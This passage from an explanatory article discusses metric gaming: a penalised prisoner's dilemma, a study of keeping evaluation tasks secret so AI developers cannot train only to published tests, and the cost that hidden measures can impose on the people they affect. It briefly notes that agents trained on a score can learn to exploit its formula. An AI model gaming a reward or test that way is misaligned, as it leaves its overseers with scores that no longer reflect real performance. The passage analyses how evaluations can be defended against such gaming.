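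The starting point may also be part of the problem. Kwon and colleagues tested a related limit in their prisoner's dilemma with degrees of cooperation by penalising the players for moving away from their original, selfish rewards. Stronger penalties pulled the players back towards no cooperation, which worsened both the designer's objective and the players' average loss. For example, if the designer wants both players to choose 0.4, each loses 0.52 at that target but 1 when neither cooperates.

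### Keeping part of the metric secret

Learners cannot aim at a test they do not know about. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this idea for companies that develop AI models and want high scores from an evaluator. If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, a company has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private collection, the company does best by improving at everything it thinks might appear. This works well only if the company's guesses roughly match what matters to society.

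Using more tasks per round makes the score more reliable but reveals more of the collection. In Truong and colleagues' model, if there are 100 possible tasks, the limit on how badly the company's efforts can be misdirected is 9% of its maximum after ten rounds with one task each. With five tasks per round, the limit is 33%, but the scores vary randomly less than half as much. To stop the problem from growing, the evaluator has to keep finding new tasks that fill gaps in the collection.

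Keeping part of a metric secret protects it less when agents train on the score, because they can learn to exploit a formula without knowing it. The secret part therefore has to stay out of the reward.

The main objection to secrecy is that the people affected cannot check or challenge a rule they are not allowed to see. The owner of a robot in the warehouse might lose a contract because of an error in a hidden measure. The operator could publish the general aims and let an independent auditor inspect the secret tests, but the owner would have to trust the auditor.
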